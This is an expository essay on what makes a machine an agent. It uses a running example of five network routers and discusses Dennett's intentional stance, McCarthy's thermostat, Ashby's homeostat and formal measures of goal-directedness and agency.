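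He compares the model with two that cannot learn. One always makes the correct move because its designers wired it to. The other always moves at random and succeeds half the time. He denies both even thin agency because neither acquired the mechanism that produces its output. On his account, then, neither randomness nor success is enough for agency. The wired model resembles the plain router with its fixed table, and the random one resembles the noisy router.

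In another version of the game, the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. From then on, the wired model would be wrong every time. A learning model can recover, but only slowly if its old weights don't fade. If one move has a weight of 100 and the other a weight of 1, for example, the model would try the newly correct move only about once in a hundred times. Models whose weights fade faster recover sooner, but they never become as reliable while the arrows keep their meaning.

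Räz admits that the model is very simple, and that its designers still choose its structure and learning rule. His argument has a harder problem, which is that it makes agency depend on history. If an engineer copied the trained weights into a new machine, the copy would behave exactly as the original does from then on, but it would have learned nothing itself. If the original's next move is an action and the copy's first move isn't, only their histories explain the difference. It would be strange if two machines with identical abilities differed in how much control they have now.

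One could instead say that control is the ability to correct what one does, however one acquired it. The copy then has as much control as the original, because it would adjust just as well if the arrows reversed. The wired model still lacks control, because it would keep making the same mistake. This version also fits Frankfurt's driver, who guides the car because of what he would do if it left the road. How he learned to drive doesn't matter.

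On either version, the randomness doesn't have to come from physical indeterminism. Räz notes that the model can run in a deterministic world as well as in an indeterministic one, although Briegel and Müller, whose work he discusses, used it in 2015 to argue that agency is compatible with indeterminism. The model's important feature is that it keeps and uses the results of its random moves. The learning router does the same with its random trials. In each trial it picks a route for a single packet at random, just as the noisy router transmits at random moments. But if the trial goes badly, the learning router sends later packets elsewhere, whereas the noisy router carries on the same way whatever its packets do to the network.

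## Treating a machine as if it had beliefs and desires

When the learning router switches away from a slow route, an engineer might explain that the router has found out that the route is slow and wants to deliver its packets sooner. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that such a description can be literally true. He held that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by supposing that it has them. The router's owner reasoned the opposite way, taking a failure of prediction as a sign of agency.

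### Three ways to predict a router

Suppose the learning router can reach a destination through either of two neighbours, North and South. Its table lists a time of 10 units through North and 14 through South, so it normally uses North. Then the queue for North grows, and a packet sent through North takes 20 units. Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances.

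Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what the router will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. They would need to know the charge in every memory cell and the signal on every cable, then calculate the voltages until a packet left by one line or the other. Leaving quantum effects aside, this always works in principle, but nobody could do it for a router in practice.

Taking the design stance means ignoring what a device is made of and assuming that it works as its designers intended. Someone who knows the router's update rule, with a learning rate of 0.5, can calculate that one slow packet will raise the estimate for North from 10 to 15. That is above the estimate of 14 for South, so the next packet will go to South unless the router picks a route at random. Dennett's example is an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs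 on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires physics.

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the router as a rational agent that wants its packets to arrive quickly and has had the chance to learn that North is slow. South is available, so they predict that the router will soon switch to it. This prediction is vaguer, because it doesn't give the number of packets before the switch, but it requires no knowledge of the update rule or the table. The same prediction would apply to a router that learned by some other method.

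The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett's working rule is to assume that the thing believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a trusted friend's mistake. The desires attributed to people start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever they think will help them get these. Someone predicting the thing's behaviour starts by assuming that it is perfectly rational, and lowers that standard as its behaviour requires.

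Boyan and Littman's simulated routers count as rational only by a lower standard, because they kept avoiding routes that had become fast again. A rational agent who knew that traffic changes would have checked those routes occasionally, so the intentional stance would have led to a wrong prediction, while the design stance leads to the right one. The intentional stance suits the learning router better, because its random trials include such checks.

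Most people would accept that the stance is useful, but Dennett makes a much stronger claim. He holds that if using the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour in many situations, the system is a believer in the fullest sense, and its beliefs are those it has under the most predictive interpretation. He thinks human brains probably also store something like sentences that correspond to beliefs, but he treats this as a separate hypothesis that might turn out false. If he is right, a machine could reach the highest grade of agency, acting for reasons, simply by behaving in ways that can be predicted well using the stance.

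On this view, agents can still surprise us. A chess player may have 36 legal moves, only six of them good. Knowing that the player wants to win narrows the likely moves from 36 to six, which reduces an observer's uncertainty from 5.2 bits to 2.6 if the moves in each group are equally likely. The observer still can't tell which good move the player will choose, but can confidently rule out most of the bad ones.

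### Lecterns, light switches and thermostats

A story about beliefs and desires can be made to fit almost anything. Dennett gave the example of the lectern in the room where he was speaking, which might be said to believe that it was at the centre of the civilized world and to want to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern did. But everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and Dennett had chosen the belief and desire to fit. He excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

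Shoham's *Agent-oriented programming* (1993) makes a similar point with a light switch. We can describe the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and flicking it as our way of telling it what we want. Unlike the story about the lectern, this description predicts changes in behaviour. Shoham accepts that it is coherent but objects that it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

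The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. His example was a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves the heating as it is. He attributed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He attributed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating was on.

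McCarthy admitted that he chose this example partly to provoke, and that the beliefs are of only "modest intellectual benefit", since anyone can understand a thermostat without them. But the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, however they measure temperature, and beliefs can also help someone find a fault. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the one on the furnace wrongly believed that the water was cold. Each possibility suggested a different part to check. In fact, a controller couldn't shut off the hot water because a valve had stuck.

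McCarthy preferred the description that explains a thing's behaviour with the fewest beliefs, so he would ascribe none to a stone that does nothing. Complexity alone is not a reason to ascribe beliefs to a machine. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but he found it harder to say what a car might believe.

Shoham points out that talk of knowledge has already proved useful for computer networks. Engineers reasoning about how machines exchange messages said, for example, that one processor would not send its next message because it knew that another didn't yet know the network was working again. Researchers then defined this precisely: a processor knows something if it is true in every possible state of the whole network that is compatible with the processor's own state. Suppose a distant line has failed but a router has not yet received the news. The router's state is the same as if the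 line were working, so it doesn't know about the failure.

Researchers could in principle have replaced every statement about what a processor knows with a longer one about the states of the processors. In practice the longer statements were unwieldy, and the idea of knowledge helped researchers prove that their protocols had certain properties. But this kind of knowledge involves no goals, so it doesn't by itself make a router an agent.

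### A pattern under noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used six pictures to consider whether beliefs are real if they are only patterns in behaviour. Each picture had ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which made five black squares with white gaps between them. It also added random noise, from 1 per cent in the clearest picture to 50 per cent in the worst. The squares are visible in every picture except the worst, which looks like pure noise.

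To define when a pattern is real, Dennett borrowed a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A series is random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Sending one of the pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the clearest picture, with a list of the few dots that break it, takes far fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

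Listing the exceptions one at a time saves space only when there are few of them. It takes about 10 bits to identify one dot among 900, so a list of 90 exceptions is about as long as the whole record. Better codes exist, and the entropy formula gives the fewest bits they need on average. If the noise reverses each dot independently, these minimums are as follows, excluding the few extra bits needed to state the rule.

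| Share of dots reversed | Bits needed for the picture |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50 per cent noise, knowing the rule doesn't make the picture any shorter to describe, although the program used the same rule as before. Dennett concludes that this picture no longer contains the pattern. So a pattern can be present despite a lot of noise, but the noise contributes nothing to it.

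People often have good reason to use a pattern that frequently leads to wrong predictions. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on a simple pattern of squares, treats the rest as noise, and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found a complicated regularity in that noise and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. But Brown has to work harder for each prediction, so Jones can make more bets and may get just as rich. Dennett regards both patterns as real. Someone who takes the intentional stance similarly ignores much of the detail and accepts some mistakes in return for quick predictions.

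Dennett also argues that patterns of belief can be causes. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and the colour of the letters matters less than what readers take them to mean. To predict the size of the crowd, one needs to know what the sign leads people to believe. Dennett's account has an advantage here over the view that agency is an observer's ignorance, because that view can't explain anything an agent does.

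### The stance applied to the five routers

The noisy router's extra packets resemble the picture with 50 per cent noise. If it sends them at random in half of all seconds, no set of beliefs and desires can reduce the uncertainty below one bit per second. Saying that it sends packets whenever it feels like it doesn't help predict them, because that explanation would fit any record. If it sent packets in only one second out of ten, the record would have a shorter description, but only because of their frequency, not because of anything the router wanted.

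For Dennett, then, the noisy router's unpredictability counts against calling it an agent. The chess player is also unpredictable, but only among moves that serve a purpose, whereas the router has no better or worse moment to send a packet. Having a pattern isn't enough to make a machine an agent either. A router that timed its packets by the digits of pi would have a real pattern, since a short program could reproduce its record, but that program would not refer to beliefs or desires.

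The design stance is enough to predict what the plain router will do, because only its table is needed. One could add that the router wants to deliver packets and believes that the listed neighbours are the best ones. While the network is working, this description adds nothing to the prediction, as with the light switch. If a line fails, the description becomes misleading, because an agent that wanted to deliver its packets would look for another route, while the plain router keeps using the failed line.

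One could defend this interpretation by saying that the router believes the line still works, but then nothing it received could ever change that belief. Dennett thinks that needing this sort of excuse can show that an interpretation is simply wrong. His example is someone who insists that a woman didn't believe her gun was loaded, because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. Interpreting the timed router requires no such excuses, but saying that it wants its neighbours to know it is working adds nothing to a description of its schedule.

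The owner of the faulty router may suspect it of trying to spoil video calls. That suspicion could predict some of the restarts if handling video makes the processor hot. But the spite and heat explanations lead to different predictions about a large download at three in the morning, when everyone is asleep. If the router restarts then too, heat is the better explanation. The technician takes the physical stance because the router is no longer working as designed, as one would with a clock full of helium.

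The intentional stance is very useful only for the learning router. A technician may have the router's complete program without knowing what is currently in its table. McCarthy gives this as one reason to attribute beliefs even to a program one can read in full. Another is that simulating the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Without the table or a simulation, the technician can still predict that if the usual line fails, the router will settle on the fastest of the remaining routes it has had a chance to discover.

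The stance can also make some sense of the random trials. One observer might treat them as noise in otherwise sensible behaviour, while another treats them as a way of finding out about other routes. Neither can predict when the next trial will happen, but only the second has reason to expect that the router will start using a new route if its trial goes well.

Even so, attributing beliefs and desires to the router may add little. An observer can predict much the same behaviour from "it is designed to find fast routes" as from "it wants to find fast routes", and the first description belongs to the design stance. Attributing beliefs might help more when the router makes a mistake, such as avoiding a good route because of one bad delivery. The observer can say that it falsely believes the route is slow, but a technician who can see the table can say just as briefly that the route's entry is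 too high.

### A being that could compute the physics

If people attribute beliefs because they can't calculate the physics, Dennett's account might seem to make agency depend on the observer's limits after all. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. The Martians would no more need the intentional stance to predict people than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat, so from their point of view people would seem to have no beliefs.

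Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his voice. He could have placed the same order with many different movements, or someone else could have placed it, with much the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't realize this would have missed a pattern, however accurately they predicted each particle.

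He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner. She asks her husband to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating details such as how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a crash. The human's success will look like magic to the Martian unless the Martian uses the intentional stance.

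John Conway's Game of Life illustrates the same point in a simpler world with no gaps in its physics. The world is a grid of cells that are either on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid, yet mathematicians have shown that one could build a computer out of patterns of cells, and that it could run a chess program. Dennett points out that one could predict the program's next move by following a few trillion cells through several hundred thousand steps, or by looking for a good move. The second method could go wrong if the program played badly, but it would be enormously quicker.

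Dennett's reply succeeds against the charge that the pattern exists only for observers with limited abilities. Whether a different movement of the broker's fingers would have led to the same sale doesn't depend on who is watching. The Martians could calculate what would have happened in each case, and their answer should agree with ours.

But the reply makes it harder to exclude the lectern. Dennett excluded it because we learned nothing new about it by taking the intentional stance. By that standard, the Martians should exclude us too, since they already know what we are going to do. If the test is instead whether a pattern exists, the lectern, the light switch and the plain router may all count as having beliefs and desires. Many different circuits could forward packets by the same table, just as many different movements could place the same order.

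Comparing the lengths of rival descriptions might solve this problem. "It stays where it is" is shorter than any story about what the lectern believes, and the plain router's table is shorter without added desires. A description of the stockbroker's particles would be far longer than one of his plans. These comparisons don't depend on how fast anyone can calculate, and researchers have since used similar ideas to formalise the intentional stance. But Dennett's own test is weaker, because a description only has to be shorter than the full record, and several competing descriptions can pass.

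Dennett accepts that the choice of pattern is sometimes up to the observer. Two interpretations of a woman, Ella, might both predict her behaviour well over many years, although one predicts that she will kill herself and the other does not. Even if she does kill herself, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which interpretation described her real beliefs, since the one that failed in this case may have predicted her other behaviour better. His view therefore gives the observer some role, though a smaller one than the view Nozick attacked does.

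Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. For the learning router, such a program could read each entry in the table as a belief about how long a route takes. Interpreting the noisy router's packets as a series of sensible decisions would probably require inventing a separate reason for each packet, which would make the program about as long as the record of the packets.

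### How much the view admits

Many people will feel that it is a mistake to say a thermostat has beliefs. Dennett notes that treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires works, at least a little, even for clams, for apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and for lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, and that one can protect a water pump by giving it a better path.

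Dennett answers that the differences are very large but only of degree. The thermostat's states are barely about heat, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. If engineers gave it eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel, each addition would make it harder to find another job it could do without internal changes. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real belief suddenly begins. The learning router would still be near the bottom of this scale, because its table could just as well hold delivery times for parcels and vans. Some philosophers would add that any beliefs it has get their meaning only from the people who built it.

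Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher sympathetic to Dennett, proposed a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. On his view, concepts such as belief and desire are legitimate only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A hungry dog may dig, beg or open a cupboard, and its wish for food connects these different movements. A single mechanical explanation already covers everything the thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it unifies nothing further. The condition also counts against the learning router, because one update rule and its occasional random trials explain how it responds to a broken line, a long queue and a new connection.

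Another problem is that two machines can behave identically for very different reasons. Suppose a router did no learning but contained a stored response to every possible history of deliveries. The intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as it predicts the learning router's, so on Dennett's account both would have the same beliefs. Dennett can fairly answer that nobody could build such a router. If each delivery is simply fast or slow, there are more than a million trillion trillion possible histories of 100 deliveries, and any real machine that behaved so flexibly would need a more compact way to represent its surroundings. Behaviour that the intentional stance predicts is therefore good evidence of what is going on inside a machine. But someone who thinks that belief consists in those internal processes will say that the behaviour is only evidence of belief.

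## How goal-directed behaviour differs from complex behaviour

A weak chess player can't predict a world champion's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the champion. But he can predict that he will lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, made this observation in 2008 and contrasted the champion with a player who chooses legal moves at random. Both players' moves are hard to predict, but only the champion is likely to win.

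The random player's result is predictable too, since he will almost certainly lose to any competent opponent. But most ways of playing would lose, so we can predict his defeat without supposing that he is aiming for it. Very few ways of playing win, so if the champion keeps winning, something is selecting moves that lead to a win.

Behaviour can be complex or goal-directed without being both. It is complex if it takes a long description to reproduce or much computation to forecast. The middle column of the cellular automaton Rule 30 is complex in this sense, but it doesn't tend towards any outcome. A thermostat's behaviour is easy to forecast, but it is goal-directed because it brings a room to the same temperature on cold and mild days, even if someone briefly opens a window.

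### The classification of 1943

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made a similar distinction in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They first separated active behaviour, in which the object itself is the source of the energy, from passive behaviour, in which the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. They then called active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, and purposeless otherwise.

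All five routers are active in this sense, because an incoming packet may trigger a transmission but doesn't power it. This doesn't settle whether any of them has a purpose. Rosenblueth and his co-authors gave two examples of machines that behave without purpose. One was a roulette wheel, which people design to behave that way, and the other was a clock, which moves in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. The noisy router resembles the roulette wheel, and the timed router resembles the clock.

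They also asked whether purposeful behaviour uses feedback, meaning that the remaining distance from the goal guides what happens next. A frog that strikes at a fly can't correct its aim once it has started, while a homing torpedo keeps adjusting its course. The learning router's measured delivery times give it feedback too.

This classification would count a cup of hot coffee as goal-directed. The coffee supplies its own heat, and it ends up at room temperature however hot it was at first and however often someone reheats it. It even seems to use feedback, since it cools more slowly as it gets closer to room temperature. Few people would say the coffee has a goal, so reaching one outcome from many starting points is a useful sign of goal-directed behaviour but not a complete test.

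### Chance that serves a goal

Random behaviour can help a system reach a goal if something determines when the random changes stop. In the late 1940s, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that worked this way. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing from side to side. Each magnet's position controlled a current that pushed on the other magnets. Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either settled near the middle or swung to the end of their range.

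Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swung too far, its switch moved to the next setting and kept stepping until the magnets settled. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection, so that a current pushed a magnet the opposite way, the magnets would swing out and the switches would step until they reached another combination that let the magnets settle.

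An observer couldn't easily predict which combination of settings the homeostat would reach, but its magnets would probably end up near the middle. Ashby set the values at random, and after that the machine needed no source of chance. It needed only a supply of settings that didn't depend on the disturbance and a rule for keeping one that worked.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* continually uses chance to find food. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a nearly random new direction. If the concentration of food has been rising, it tumbles less often, so it swims for longer in directions that lead to more food, without having to know where the food is.

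Suppose that a bacterium can swim only left or right, and after each tumble it takes either direction with equal probability. It swims at 20 micrometres a second, and food lies to the right. Runs to the right last two seconds on average, and runs to the left last one. Over one average run in each direction, it swims 40 micrometres right and 20 left in three seconds. It therefore drifts towards the food at nearly 7 micrometres a second on average, although each direction is chosen at random. If the average run were equally long in both directions, there would be no average drift.

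The learning router uses its random trials in much the same way, while the noisy router has the bacterium's randomness without any such control.

### Sorting algorithms

Very simple programs can also do things that look purposeful but that nobody asked for. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied programs that put a row of numbers in order. Usually a single program controls the whole row. In this study, each number followed its own sorting rule, and some were "damaged" so that they failed to carry it out.

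Zhang reports that the rows of numbers could temporarily become less sorted to get round a defect. When a row contained numbers following two different sorting rules, those with the same rule unexpectedly clustered. Zhang treats such abilities as a minimal form of intelligence and describes each number as having minimal agency.

Sorting fits the idea of goal-directed behaviour fairly well, since many different rows end up in the same order. The temporary setbacks are harder to interpret, because they can happen without any defect. Suppose the row is 3, 4, 1, 2 and the rule swaps two neighbours if the larger comes first. At the start, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 3, 1, 4, 2, where only one pair is in order. Three more swaps sort the row. The row had to get worse by this measure before it got better, but the rule only ever compares two neighbours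 and takes no account of later steps.

A setback is better evidence that the system is getting round a defect if setbacks happen mainly when a defect is in the way. To test the clustering, someone could break up the clusters during a run and see whether they formed again. If they didn't, the clustering would be a surprising by-product of the sorting rather than an outcome that the system tends towards.

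### Comparing agents with devices

Several researchers have tried to replace such judgments with formal tests. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less competently. The method then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at first, then

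P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D)

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent explanations, and D is the same for the device explanations. In the general version, an explanation counts for half as much with every extra bit it takes to write down.

Orseau and colleagues compared device and agent explanations for the movements of a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device explanation could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. An agent explanation treated one of the balloons as the triangle's goal and allowed for some wrong moves. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanations did better by about 940 to 1. They also did better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When the triangle ran in circles for 25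 steps, the device explanations did better by hundreds of millions to one.

The triangle then moved at random for 100 steps, which gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device and 0.08 that it was an agent. This fits the view that random behaviour is not evidence of a goal, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1 even if both explanations are poor, as they were here. A hypothesis that the triangle picked each of the four directions with equal probability would have fitted the record about 20 times better than the device explanations did as a group.

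Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which goals the observer includes. One triangle headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent only if the agent explanations allowed for changes of goal. Otherwise, the device explanations fitted its movement better. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and reflects what the observer already knows.

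### Changing what actions do

Very different systems can have the same record of past behaviour. The web page *Levels of Agency Demo* (2024) shows this with three programs that each move a blue square towards food. At first they behave identically. When the user moves the food, one program still goes right, wherever the food is. When the user adds a wall, only one of the other two can plan a way round it.

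*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on such changes. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. A test based on actual behaviour might count the rock as an agent because it blocks the pipe as well as anything could, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

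The test needs a list of variables, such as which line the router uses and how long the packet takes. An experimenter then does the following:

1. Change how the outcome depends on the action, give the system a chance to detect this, and see whether its policy changes.
2. Stop the action from having any effect, and repeat the change. The policy should no longer respond, because there is nothing to gain.
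3. Stop the outcome from affecting anything further, and repeat the change. If the policy still responds, the system pursues that outcome for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, while going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the mouse learns that the cheese is now usually on the left, it will go left instead. It will also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but it learns that the ice has become so slippery that it usually slips the opposite way. But if getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, it will stop adapting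 to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

An experimenter could test the routers by secretly swapping two cables, so that packets meant for the neighbour North go to South and vice versa. The learning router would measure slower deliveries and change its table. The plain router would keep using the same socket, and the noisy router would keep sending extra packets at random. The homeostat does well on this test, because reversing a connection changes its currents and its switches respond.

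An ordinary thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues accept this result, but they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The learning router would also fail the test if an engineer switched off its updates, even though its packets might follow the same routes for years.

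The proof that this procedure identifies agents correctly assumes that the system finds the best policy after every change and never switches between equally good policies without a reason. These are strong assumptions, and the learning router would sometimes violate each of them. The procedure also can't separate agents that share a goal. If all the routers in a network worked to shorten the same average delivery time, the procedure would identify a single agent making all their decisions.

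### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how strongly a system pursues a goal, which a yes-or-no test doesn't show. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is based on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has one helps predict its behaviour.

The method starts with a possible goal and works out what behaviour to expect from systems that pursue it with every degree of skill. For each degree of skill it uses the most random behaviour that would succeed that often, to avoid assuming anything else about the system. It then finds which of these models best predicts the actual behaviour, and compares that model with one that treats all options as equally likely. For a single choice among n options, the formula is

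score = maximum of the average of [log₂ m(choice) − log₂ (1/n)]

where m(choice) is the probability that a model gives to the option the system actually takes, and the maximum is over the models. With more than one choice, the terms add up. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the result in bits.

Suppose a router can send each packet by route A or route B. Either is equally likely to be faster, and the router has measurements that can tell it which. The possible goal is "use the faster route". Each model picks the faster route with some probability q, and a router that actually does so with probability p gets

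score = 1 + p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q)

The best model has q equal to p. If the router chooses the faster route 90 per cent of the time, p is 0.9 and the score is 1 − 0.14 − 0.33, or about 0.53 bits per packet. If it chooses at random, p is ½ and the score is 0. The score approaches 1 as the router gets closer to always choosing the faster route.

| What the router does | Score for "use the faster route" | Score for "use route A" |
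|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the faster route 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 |
| Always uses the faster route | 1 | 0 |
| Always uses route A | 0 | 1 |
| Always uses the slower route | 1 | 0 |

Over 20 packets, the router that picks the faster route 90 per cent of the time typically supplies about 10.6 bits of evidence, or odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the best model over random choice. An unpredictable router can therefore provide strong evidence of a goal, but only because its choices are more predictable once one knows which route is faster.

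In the last row of the table, a router that always picks the slower route scores as highly as one that always picks the faster, on the reasoning that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give a negative score to a system that consistently fails.

The measure also reflects how hard a goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues simulated a program that had to cross a grid while wind pushed it towards a cliff. Its score for reaching the goal fell towards 0 as its moves became more random. When they enlarged the goal area, the score fell even for a program that moved perfectly, since more ways of moving would have succeeded. For the same reason, we learn little about what a chess player was trying to do when he loses to a champion.

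### Choosing the goals to consider

A router that always uses route A scores 0 for one goal and 1 for another. Both scores are correct, but someone has to decide which goals to consider. If these include goals about the system's own outputs, any deterministic system can get the maximum score. For example, a router that sends messages on a 30-second timer would get it for the goal "send a message every 30 seconds".

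Some random behaviour would also score well. Suppose the noisy router sends an extra packet in one second out of ten, at random. For the goal "keep the line quiet", it scores 0.53 bits per second, the same as the router that finds the faster route 90 per cent of the time. It scores this high because it is compared with a router that sends in half of all seconds, but it sends rarely only because its noise source produces few signals.

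The score also depends on the range of situations measured. If route A was faster throughout the measurement, a router that always used A would score 1 for "use the faster route". MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help separate real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour so far. A low score can also be misleading, because a system may pursue a goal that nobody thought to measure.

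McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that it takes little for a system's behaviour to fit some goal. They describe a system as a process that receives inputs and produces outputs. An interpretation of the system consists of the surroundings it supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to bring about success at least once.

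Every system has a permissible interpretation by this standard. One can suppose that the noisy router believes success is impossible, in which case nothing it does could improve its chances. A more informative interpretation would fit only one pattern of behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists only for deterministic systems. If tossing a coin is the best way to succeed, both results must be equally good. Always sending and never sending would then work just as well, so goals and beliefs can't explain why the router tosses a coin.

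Their result assumes that the system has unlimited memory. Suppose a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one-in-four chance of leaving at the right one, which is the best he can do. Random behaviour can therefore be the best way to pursue a goal when memory is limited. But to explain the driver's behaviour this way, one has to know what he wants and what he can't remember, and neither can be learned from his unpredictability alone.

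### Whether goals depend on a frame

Entropy, which physicists use to measure uncertainty about a system's state, offers another way to identify goals. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, points out that this uncertainty falls when many starting points lead to one outcome. She argues that the reverse also holds, so an observer can attribute a goal to a system wherever its entropy falls. But the basic laws of physics never destroy information about the starting point, and only move it elsewhere. Whether entropy falls therefore depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary.

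Her example is Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in which a gas fills two chambers joined by a small door. A demon opens the door for molecules coming from the right and closes it to those coming from the left, until all the gas is on the left. If there are 100 molecules, each of which could have started on either side, the uncertainty about their sides falls from 100 bits to 0, as if the gas had the goal of shrinking. But the demon's memory now records where each molecule came from. If the system includes the demon, the total uncertainty has not fallen, and on this account the goal disappears.

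Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing what to leave out. On her account, even the cooling coffee could have a goal, since its entropy falls as its heat escapes. She answers that observers attribute goals when doing so helps them predict well with little effort, and don't bother when they can easily see where the order comes from. That explains why people don't say the coffee wants to cool down, but it also makes agency depend largely on what is convenient for the observer.

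A simpler way to understand the example is that the molecules end up on the left however they start, whether or not an observer includes the demon in the system. An observer who draws the boundary around the gas is choosing which fact to describe, and that fact would be true without the choice. Noticing the demon changes the explanation, since it is the demon that would respond if the gas began to leak back.

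In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a choice that the system doesn't determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

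The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the first choice with someone who uses a stick to feel their way. The stick might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For the second, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their test gives different answers for different lists of variables. For the third, Abel and colleagues consider a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees. One could say its goal is 20 degrees, just as one could say a rock's goal is to roll downhill, so some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

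Their fourth condition is hard to apply to the learning router. The router seems to adapt because its table changes, but its update rule never changes, and given the same history of deliveries and the same random numbers, it would always do the same thing. Someone could therefore describe it as a fixed rule that maps histories to packets, and under that description it adapts no more than the plain router does.

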